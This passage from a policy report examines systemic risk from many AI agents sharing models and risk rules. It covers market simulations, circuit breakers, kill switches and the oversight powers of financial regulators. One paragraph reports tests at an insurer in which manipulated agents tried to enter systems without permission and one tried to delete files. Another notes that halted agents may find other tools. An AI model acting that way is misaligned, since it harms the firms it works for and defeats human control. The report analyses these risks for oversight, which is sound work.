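| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| Personalisation share of 0.8 instead of 0.4 | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Varied risk rules | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| Cap on agents' combined trading, loosest version | −27% (±9) | −3 (±27) |
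| Cap on agents' combined trading, tightest version | −59% (±8) | +58 (±112) |
| Five-day trades, varied rules and a medium cap together | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

Adding independent noise to agents' views doesn't lower the risk floor, because the noise cancels out across agents and leaves the shared part of their views in place. Suppose the views have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the risk floor, which is their product, is 0.5. Independent noise with a variance of 1 doubles the variance and halves the correlation, so the floor is still 0.5. A supervisor who tracked only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the noise had reduced the risk. In the simulation, strong noise also made agents turn over their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, which cost clients more than 2% a year.

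The tightest cap took effect when agents' combined trading reached 10% of a day's volume, and then limited it to 5%. It applied on 54% of days, so it was more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. The medium cap applied on 15% of days when Kohli used it alone, but on only 0.7% when it was combined with varied rules and slower trades, because trading then seldom reached the threshold.

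Part of the benefit of slower trading may come from how Kohli measures it. Spreading trades over ten days lowered tail liquidation by 36%, but the measure covers only five days, so it captures about half of a ten-day sale. Under the square-root law, half the selling moves the price 71% as far, so the measure would show a reduction of about 29% even if the price eventually fell just as far. This is less of a problem for the combination, which reduced the largest agent-driven decline at any point by an average of 62% when Kohli replayed seven historical downturns. In the 2020 replay, it cut the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points, though with a margin of ±263.

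The combination also reduced tail liquidation by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. In a harsher test, in which buyers retreated much further when markets were turbulent, one of the three markets without the combination collapsed completely, while all three with it stayed stable. The combination's effect on clients varied too much between these runs to be distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude that it did not measurably harm them than that it benefited them.

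Kohli's model leaves out traders who anticipate what agents will do. If every agent takes five days to sell, a hedge fund that notices the first day's orders can sell ahead of the remaining four days' orders. Slow trading makes this easier, which could cancel some of the benefit of spreading sales out.

### Matching the measure to the rule

Varied limits reduce selling because agents with higher limits can tolerate some rise in volatility before they have to sell. Suppose that a fully invested portfolio normally moves 1.2% a day, and that a bad day raises the estimate to 1.52%, as in the earlier example of a volatility rule. If every agent has a limit of 1.2%, every agent sells 21% of its shares. If instead a third of agents have a limit of 1.0%, a third 1.2% and a third 1.4%, they sell 18%, 21% and 8% of a full holding, respectively. The average sale is 15.5%, about a quarter less, although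 the average limit is unchanged.

When every agent had a volatility rule, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65% (±20), while five-day trading cut it by 19% (±14). When every agent instead halved its shareholdings after a 15% loss, five-day trading cut tail liquidation by 34% (±17). Varying the rules cut it by 8% (±12), so it may have had no effect.

Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse, that slow trading should make volatility rules less destabilizing. If agents' own sales lower prices by 5% in one day, they add 25 to the squared returns from which agents estimate volatility. Five daily falls of 1% add only 5 in total. But in the full simulation, most of the volatility came from the market itself, and slow trading cannot change that part.

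In practice, loss rules already trigger at different points in a market fall because clients hold different proportions of their money in shares. A client with 90% in shares reaches a 15% loss when shares fall about 17%, and one with 60% when they fall 25%. The problem with these rules is the size of each sale, and slower trading addresses that.

Varied limits can conflict with an adviser's duty to the client. Kohli argues that clients remain protected because each still has a limit. But two clients with identical needs might get limits of 1.0% and 1.4%, and the one with the looser limit would lose more in a crash. A firm could reduce this conflict by varying limits only within the range that suits each client, though a narrow range would mean less variety.

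### The case for different models

Agents' shared views mostly move money from one share to another, so adding providers did not reduce market-wide selling. Kohli's figures hardly support his conclusion that model diversity would still help against crowding in single shares. Even when agents traded aggressively on their views, having ten equal providers changed the agents' effect on single shares by only −3% (±5). More personalised advice changed it by −9% (±7). In the ordinary version of the market, the combination of trading measures lowered it by 33% (±3), so changing how agents trade seems to be the better remedy for crowding too.

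Nagaraj and Lee, by contrast, want authorities to limit dependence on any one foundation model before a problem occurs. Much of their apparent conflict with Kohli comes from considering different harms. Nagaraj and Lee are concerned with a shock that hits everyone using a model, and Kohli's experiment with faulty providers also found that diversity limits that harm. For ordinary market-wide selling, the risk rule is what agents share in his simulation. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem would apply equally to a shared rule, but their policy advice concerns only shared models.

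Ross and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with that advice. If capable models from different companies make similar mistakes, limiting each provider's share leaves much of the risk floor in place. The larger comparisons of exam answers support the same conclusion. However, an outage or a tampered model can be confined to one provider, even if that provider's models give similar answers to a rival's. The evidence therefore supports using several providers more for keeping services running and containing attacks than for avoiding shared errors of judgement.

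Tieman and Markou's results suggest reducing shared errors by choosing models for how differently they write instead of by who made them. Teams chosen this way made fewer errors under majority vote, but when at least four of the five models had to agree, they left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the rest. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is modest partly because the available models vary so little, even across 20 providers, and that developers would have to build more varied models for a larger benefit. If regulators rewarded a high diversity score, though, developers might change how their models write without changing the mistakes those models make.

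### Limits on shared dependence

A rule that makes each firm use several providers could make the firms more alike. Suppose there are four firms and four providers, and each provider independently fails on 1% of days. A firm can cope with losing a quarter of its agents but not half. If each firm relies on a different provider, each firm stops on 1% of days, and all four stop together about once in 100 million days. If every firm divides its agents equally among the four providers, a firm stops only when at least two providers fail, which happens on about 0.06% of days, but all four firms then stop together.

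Dividing the work is better for each firm and greatly reduces the total number of stoppages, but it makes a complete shutdown far more likely. A supervisor of individual firms would probably require dividing the work, while a supervisor of hospitals or payment companies might accept more frequent single failures to avoid losing every provider of a service at once.

An alternative is to cap each model provider's share of the whole market. With the market shares given earlier, a 30% cap would move 10% of enterprise use to other providers. It would also move about half of consumer use, mostly to companies that now have a small fraction of the leader's customers. Many people would end up with a model they had not chosen, possibly a less accurate one. A cap covering only critical services, such as payments, would disrupt fewer people and would address the failures that matter most.

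### How market circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity automatically once a threshold is crossed, does not require anyone to change models. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current system:

1. A computer compares the S&P 500 index with the previous day's close every second.
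2. If the index is down 7%, all US exchanges stop trading shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither applies after 3:25 p.m.
3. Each share then reopens with an auction, which matches waiting buyers and sellers.
4. If the index is down 20%, trading stops for the day.

A halt interrupts the loop in which falling prices cause more selling. It gives investors time to find out what happened and buyers time to arrive. It does not change the rules that made agents sell, so agents that still exceed their risk limits will sell again when trading resumes.

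The US breaker stopped trading once before 2020, in October 1997, and four times in March 2020. On three of those four days, the index closed below the 7% threshold. The pandemic was a good reason for prices to fall, so those closes don't show that the halts failed. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, because price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. But the group consisted of exchanges and industry representatives, advised by large trading firms, and quotes might have become steadier anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose just after the market reopened, but that buyers also returned to the shares that had fallen most. On balance, it concluded that the halts helped.

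### Selling before the halt

An expected halt can also cause selling, because investors who still hold shares when trading stops cannot react to further news. Some sell early, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a model of a market with and without a breaker, then checks the model's predictions against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose, and further falls became more likely. This fits the theory, but a market that has just fallen 6% would probably be turbulent even without a breaker.

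China's experience is a warning against tight thresholds. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Chen told her that a threshold should be wider where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for signs of a malfunctioning market instead of relying on price alone.

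Other evidence contradicts the magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) reports that traders also held back just before the US halts of March 2020, but the WFE represents the exchanges that run such halts, so it is not neutral. Clapham's result may differ from Chen's because a short interruption leaves investors much less exposed than a halt that could last all day.

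AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. An agent can continuously calculate the distance to the threshold, and agents on the same model might all decide to leave at the same distance. Kohli's simulation cannot show this, because his agents follow fixed rules and do not anticipate a halt. An agent that expects his cap on combined trading also has a reason to sell before the cap applies. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect, though agents could learn to anticipate that halt too.

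### Halts for AI traders

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need an AI version of the circuit breaker or kill switch to curb or suspend trading across the whole market if malfunctioning models set off a crash. She presented this as an idea to explore in the Bank of England's simulations, not as a policy. Existing breakers respond to a fall whatever its cause, but a breaker for faulty AI would need a person or an automatic test to decide within minutes that the models were at fault.

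South Korea already has a halt aimed at automated trading. Its "sidecar" stops program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, for five minutes after share index futures have been down at least 5% for a minute. The exchange used it on 5 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The next morning the main index fell more than 8%, and the exchange stopped all trading for 20 minutes. That was its tenth circuit breaker of the year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

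On 28 July, both kinds of halt occurred in one morning (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reports growing doubts about whether sidecars still work. These cases cannot settle whether they do, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pause. But they show that pausing automated trading for five minutes is not enough to stop a fall when other investors also want to sell.

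Halting only the AI agents could make a price fall worse. In the market Ross and colleagues describe, a halt would help if the agents had all read false comments, but it would remove useful buyers if their information was accurate. A rule that stopped only the agents' sales would keep those buyers, but it would also prevent clients with good reason to sell from doing so.

### When stopping is itself harmful

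A trader who cannot sell for 15 minutes usually loses little, but a halt does more harm where people need the service to continue. Suppose that agents handle 10,000 payments an hour in a system that can process 12,000. After a one-hour halt, 10,000 payments are waiting, and the system can clear only 2,000 of them an hour on top of new ones, so it needs five hours to catch up. During that time, wages and bill payments arrive late. The backlog could be worse if every agent resends its payments as soon as the halt ends.

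Slowing agents down may work better than stopping them completely. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes staged circuit breakers for economies of AI agents. The first stages would raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act, and the last would pause all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. Full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

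Whoever writes the rule must decide which actions count as "non-essential", which is difficult. In a clinic, agents could stop rearranging routine appointments while continuing to book urgent ones, but a booking fault might affect both. Staff would then have to take over, which is possible only if the clinic still has enough people who know how. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change can leave the records inconsistent. Such an agent needs points where it can stop safely and a way to undo an unfinished step.

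Limits on withdrawals from a bank or fund have these problems and also a magnet effect. A limit on how much money agents can move in an hour would slow a run, but customers who expect the limit have a reason to leave early. US regulators dropped a similar rule for money-market funds in 2023. In March 2020, investors had withdrawn fastest from funds that were close to the point at which they could charge for withdrawals or block them.

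It may also be hard to stop agents at all. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places to intervene, from the model and the agent's tools to the computers and their power supply, and argues that no single halt stops the whole system. An agent that loses access to one tool may try again or find another. Exchanges have a simpler task, but they did not all stop together in March 2020. The futures exchange CME halted trading manually about a minute after the others, and around 4,400 contracts were traded in the gap.

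Who can stop the agents also depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A hospital can switch off all its own agents, and a payment network can suspend its members' agents, but nobody can switch off every agent on the open internet.

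Nagaraj and Lee argue that a circuit breaker cannot help against irreversible harm. In their model, an irreversible event strikes before any monitor can react. If its chance is 1% a month, the chance of at least one in a year is 11%, regardless of monitoring. This assumes that no intervention affects when the event happens, but in a population of agents, a halt may still limit how many repeat the same action. If a faulty update reached firms over an hour, stopping the other agents after the first stolen records appeared could protect many customers.

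### Why firms will not do this alone

Each firm has reasons to choose the most accurate model and to let its agents sell immediately, even if everyone would be better off with more varied models and slower trading. Suppose ten firms must each sell one unit of a bond priced at 100. Every unit sold lowers the price by 1, and the price recovers a fifth of each day's fall overnight.

- If all ten sell today, the price falls to 90 and they receive 95 on average.
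- If all ten spread their sales equally over two days, they receive 95.5.
- If nine spread their sales and one sells everything today, that firm receives 97.25.

Selling today pays better whatever the others do, so all ten sell today and receive 95. Kohli's finding that slower trading benefits clients does not solve this problem, because he slowed every agent at once. A firm that waited alone would often sell after its rivals had lowered the price. Varied risk limits have a similar problem. A firm that gives some clients looser limits may have to explain their losses, while everyone benefits from a calmer market.

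A common rule would remove the advantage of selling first. Kohli suggests that supervisors treat the settings of client-protection rules as a macroprudential variable. Supervisors could then require a spread of limits across the market, much as they set capital requirements for banks. To be fair to clients, a firm might assign limits at random within each client's suitable range and tell clients it does so.

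Breeden also raised the possibility that agents' objectives could include public policy aims. To protect market stability, an agent would have to weigh its client's gain from a sale against the harm the sale does to others. But one small order has almost no effect on the price, so an agent that considered only its own order would sell as before. It would have to consider what would happen if every agent in its position sold too. For copies of one model reading the same news, that scenario is close to a forecast, because many of them probably will make the same decision.

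Under such an objective, agents would still put their clients second when clients most need help. Savers might switch to a rival whose agents did not do this, so the objective too would have to apply to everyone. Any mistake in it would then expose all of them to the same new risk. For example, agents that had learned to hold falling shares for the sake of stability would all keep their clients invested for too long if the companies really were failing.

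## Who has the power to oversee a population of agents

Hardly any authority can impose a rule for populations of AI agents on every firm involved. Under most existing rules, supervisors examine one firm or one model at a time, and the few powers that cover shared suppliers are mainly for keeping services running.

### One bank or one model at a time

US bank regulators have long asked banks to manage "model risk", the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC, which supervises national banks, introduces the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers how a bank develops, validates and monitors its models, including those it buys from vendors.

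Suppose 40 banks score loan applicants with one vendor's model, which slightly overrates people with irregular incomes. Each bank's validators might find a small error whose cost their bank could easily absorb. The guidance does not call for anyone to add up the 40 errors, although all the banks would take the resulting losses in the same recession.

The 2011 version had the same gap, but the new one also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to include. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. Other rules still require banks to operate safely. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks had relied heavily on the earlier guidance, so many will probably keep their old procedures. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about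 banks' use of AI, including agents.

The EU's AI Act does use the term "systemic risk", but applies it to single models. Article 3(65), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as a risk with three features:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
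- It can spread at scale to the products and services that others build on the models.

Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the classification by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

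In the financial sense, systemic risk is a property of a population and depends on how its members overlap and react to one another. A few hundred laboratories might use a very powerful model, while a cheap, modest one runs half of all advice agents. The Act would automatically cover the first. The second is the greater danger to a market, but the Act would cover it only if the Commission decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent. The Commission may take reach into account by considering the number of business users.

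A provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. These duties would help with a flaw in one widely used model, which is a systemic risk in both senses. They would help less if ten companies' models all misread the same news report, because each company would have to assess its own model but not check whether the models fail together.

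### Powers over shared suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can supervise some technology companies directly because so many financial firms depend on them. The EU's powers come from its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The UK regime grew out of concern about cloud computing. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight of them, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024).

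| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who designates a supplier | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, after consulting regulators and the supplier |
| First designations | 19 companies, November 2025 | Four companies, July 2026 |
| Main test | Effect of a large failure, importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, concentration, and difficulty of replacing it | Whether a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
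| What regulators can do | Demand information, inspect, and recommend changes | Demand information, and make and enforce rules |
| Last resort | National authorities can order financial firms to stop using the supplier | Regulators can restrict or ban its services to financial firms |

Neither group of designated companies includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the EU's 19 as providers of cloud services, data centres, networks and technology made for financial firms. The UK's four are Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the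 designations but thought the government might need to add specific AI firms.

The existing designations cover part of the AI supply chain, because the cloud companies also sell access to models. If a bank reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, UK regulators can examine the resilience of Amazon's service and ask how Amazon manages its dependence on Anthropic. But they have no direct power under this regime over how Anthropic trains or updates the model.

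If the UK designated a model provider, the provider would have to identify the services that the financial system depends on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents. If the EU designated it, it would have to let supervisors inspect it or face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. It could reject the supervisors' recommendations if it explained why. A provider based outside the EU would also need an EU subsidiary within a year of designation for financial firms to keep using it.

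Cecchetti and colleagues are more pessimistic about the EU's powers in their report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). They state that DORA applies to critical providers only for their cloud computing, and that it aims at resilience without considering the systemic risks these providers create. Their reading of DORA's scope seems too narrow, because the definition of covered services in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* includes digital and data services supplied "on an ongoing basis", which appears to fit paid access to an AI model well.

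Their second point is harder to answer, because a model could always be available and still cause errors in every agent that runs on it. Regulators might treat a faulty update as a failure of the service. But if the model works as its provider described, and many agents misjudge a bank because of the same error in it, the provider has probably met its resilience duties. Designation also cannot stop a government from ordering a model's withdrawal, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026, although it could require the provider to plan for a withdrawal.

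EU supervisors have already applied DORA to advanced AI, but through the firms that use it. On 31 July 2026 they set out how they expected financial firms to address the technology risks of frontier models, especially cyberattacks. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) expects that firms will pass these demands on to their suppliers through contracts. A contract can give one customer the right to information and notice of changes, but a single bank has no reason to ask what would happen if all the provider's customers acted on the same error.

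The data collected under DORA may be its most useful contribution for a macroprudential supervisor. According to CNMV (2025), Spain's securities regulator, the designation process began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. These registers are an early version of a map showing which firms depend on which providers. If firms also had to record which model each agent runs on, supervisors could identify common exposures that they now guess at from market shares.

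A 1962 law lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. That power covers only those services and does not extend to a model provider's work for other customers.

### What authorities have proposed

Four official bodies have made proposals that go further than these rules. None of the proposals has given a supervisor a new legal power.

The ESRB report of December 2025, by Cecchetti and colleagues, has the longest list of proposals. It recommends changes to capital requirements. It also suggests higher liquidity requirements, so that banks can survive faster withdrawals, and circuit breakers that cover more of the market. Central banks may need to lend to more types of institutions at much shorter notice. Firms might have to show enough "sophistication" to understand the AI they use, much as bank managers must show that they are fit for their jobs. Funds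 and insurers might have to label products that rely on AI.

Some of these ideas would help more than others with the risks of a shared model. Extra liquidity protects a bank whatever causes the withdrawals. A saver would learn little about common exposures from a label that mentions AI unless it also named the model, and even then the saver could not see how many others depended on it. The report is advice from a scientific committee, and it presents the proposals as ideas that need further analysis.

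In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation on AI titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It lists correlated behaviour among the risks of relying on common models, data or infrastructure, and warns that such behaviour could amplify herding and worsen shortages of cash during market stress.

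However, its 12 recommended practices are for individual institutions. A firm should record which AI suppliers it depends on, include them in its continuity plans and prepare an alternative, such as another provider or manual work. But these plans cannot all work if most firms choose the same alternative. Only one suggestion, joint tests and exercises with AI providers, would give firms much chance of discovering this.

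The final version of the FSB's practices appeared on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB had added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, and that the practices remain voluntary. In one of its case studies, people manipulated AI agents during tests at a large life insurer into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete files. The insurer's own tests could reveal this weakness, but not how many competitors' agents would fall for the same trick on the same day.

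Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption of AI across the financial system will stay on the FSB's agenda next year. But the FSB cannot bind its members, so any stricter standard would still need national laws or rules.

Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund called in July for stronger oversight, better data and closer coordination, including system-wide maps of AI dependencies. The IMF cannot give orders to banks or model providers either, but it regularly assesses countries' financial systems and could ask during those assessments whether a supervisor has such a map.

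The Bank of England comes closest to having both the ideas and the powers to act on them. It has added AI to its existing stress tests, and Sarah Breeden has raised AI circuit breakers and stronger recovery arrangements as questions for study. The Bank also helps to oversee critical third parties. Its Financial Policy Committee sets the countercyclical buffer and can recommend that the government extend financial regulation to new activities. If simulations showed that common risk rules were dangerous, the UK would have a body with a mandate to say so and some power to act.

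### Nobody watches the whole population outside finance

No comparable body exists for the other work that agents do. An employment regulator can investigate an employer, and a health regulator can examine a hospital or a medical product. But when one vendor screened applicants for 156 employers, the evidence that some people were rejected everywhere they applied was in the vendor's records, and investigating any one employer would not have revealed it.

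One option is to extend the reach of financial authorities, which already have the methods and are used to thinking about whole systems. Their current mandate already gives some grounds for this. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a failure of AI in a power grid or telecoms network could quickly become a financial crisis if it stopped payments and trading. This argument does not cover rejected job applicants or missed cases of sepsis, which might do enormous harm without affecting any bank. Central bankers also have no special knowledge of what makes a clinic safe, and voters might reasonably object to their running one.

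Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have experts who test advanced models, often before release, and could run a correlation audit across providers at modest cost. But they mostly depend on developers' cooperation, and they lack deployers' records of how many agents are running and what rules those agents follow. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has more legal authority. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It could also ask several providers the same questions and compare the answers, although the AI Act gives it no explicit duty to look for shared errors.

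A shared reporting utility would leave these bodies in place and give them common data. Deployers would report which models their agents use, how many decisions the agents make, and what serious failures occur. Providers would report outages and major updates. An employment regulator could then look up which employers share a screening model, and a health regulator could do the same for hospitals. Kohli's method of adding up masked totals could protect some confidential figures.

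Both kinds of reporting have precedents. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation incidents since 1976, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. After the 2008 crisis, governments required firms to report derivatives trades to central databases so that authorities could see who was exposed to whom. In the early years, the two parties' reports of the same trade often did not match. A register of agents would probably have worse problems at first, because firms do not yet agree on what counts as one agent or on how to identify a model that a vendor has modified.

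The utility looks like the best starting point, since each regulator would keep the field it understands. But if the utility collects data, the institutes test models and sector regulators enforce rules, each can assume that another is watching the whole system. In the experiments on teams of programming agents, the most reliable remedy for that kind of neglect was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the entire system. Governments would probably also need to make one body responsible for reporting on joint failures, even if it cannot issue orders.

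### The case against a new mandate

The simplest objection is that little of this has happened. The FSB found little evidence that correlated AI behaviour has affected markets, few traders let generative AI act alone, and the harm from Fable 5's suspension was modest. The most worrying numbers come from simulations and exam questions. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that early rules may hold back useful technology, while late ones may arrive after authorities have lost control. They therefore recommend phasing rules in and keeping them flexible.

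Costs are a second reason for caution, and they are hard to weigh against a risk that nobody has measured. Suppose a reporting scheme costs $200 million a year and would halve the damage from a $20 billion joint failure. It would save $10 billion per failure, so it pays for itself if such failures would happen at least once every 50 years on average. Three years without a failure would be almost no evidence about whether they happen that often, because the probability of such a run is 94% if the annual chance of failure is 2% and 99.4% if it is 0.2%.

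The same calculation weakens the first objection, because both sides would expect a short record without disasters. But this doesn't mean authorities should act as if the higher figure were true. A supervisor with poor data might cap the wrong provider or slow down agents that were stabilising a market. Supervision might also reassure people without good reason, since firms may take less care once they believe an official is watching for problems on their behalf.

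These arguments count much more against binding limits than against collecting information. A government can simplify or drop a bad reporting form, but it cannot easily restore a provider that lost its customers to a market-share cap, and savers cannot recover what they lost because a badly designed rule made their agents wait. It also costs firms less to report which model they use than to replace it. The evidence so far therefore supports giving somebody the duty to measure the population of agents, but not yet a general power to control it.

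### How rules can make agents more alike

Regulation can also push firms to act alike, which is the problem a new mandate would be meant to solve. The UK's old solvency test for life insurers gave many firms a reason to sell shares at the same time. Rules for AI could have a similar effect by steering firms towards the same models. Adrian has warned about supervisors who implicitly favour a few providers.

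A supervisor can lead banks to choose the same model without publishing an approved list. Suppose a bank must spend $2 million to show that an unfamiliar model is safe, but only $500,000 if the supervisor has already accepted that model at another bank. Each of 20 banks would gain $1 million more from a model suited to its own customers than from the accepted one. That is less than the extra $1.5 million it would spend to show that the model is safe, so all 20 choose the accepted model.

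Several of the FSB's practices could favor large AI providers over new ones, although each practice is sensible for a single firm. They encourage firms to prefer more explainable AI where feasible, to obtain standard documents about a model, and to use independent certificates as assurance about a provider. A large provider can spread the cost of this paperwork over thousands of customers, which a new one cannot do. This is a prediction from incentives, because the final practices are less than two months old and nobody can observe their effect yet. The requirement to plan for alternatives may offset some of the advantage.

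Screening out bad models also has benefits, but it may not make the population as a whole safer. If approval reduced each agent's typical error by 20% but raised the correlation between agents' errors from 0.3 to 0.5, the risk floor would rise from 0.30 to 0.32.

Even if firms went on using many models, those models may come to behave alike if developers tune them to pass the same regulator's tests. In Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment, tuning made models from rival developers more likely to reject the same applicant, though partly because the models' judgement improved. Nobody tuned those models for a regulator, so the experiment only suggests what might happen.

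Rules about risk limits could also make agents act alike. If a regulator told every adviser to reduce clients' shareholdings when volatility passed a set level, the rule would create the kind of common trigger that caused most of the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

Authorities could also make it cheaper for firms to use different models from one another. If authorities shared their validation work on several models, a bank would pay no more to use the third most popular model than the most popular one. Before issuing a rule, they could simulate what happens when every firm follows it, as well as check whether it protects an individual firm that does.

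Supervisors may also come to rely on the same AI system. Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to build their own systems where possible, since those that depend on a commercial tool may have to rely on the industry's assurances about it. They also recommend that EU authorities pool their resources, because few could afford this alone. But if supervisors in all 27 countries used one pooled system, they would miss the same problems, so the pool would need to pay for at least two systems, built by different teams from different data.
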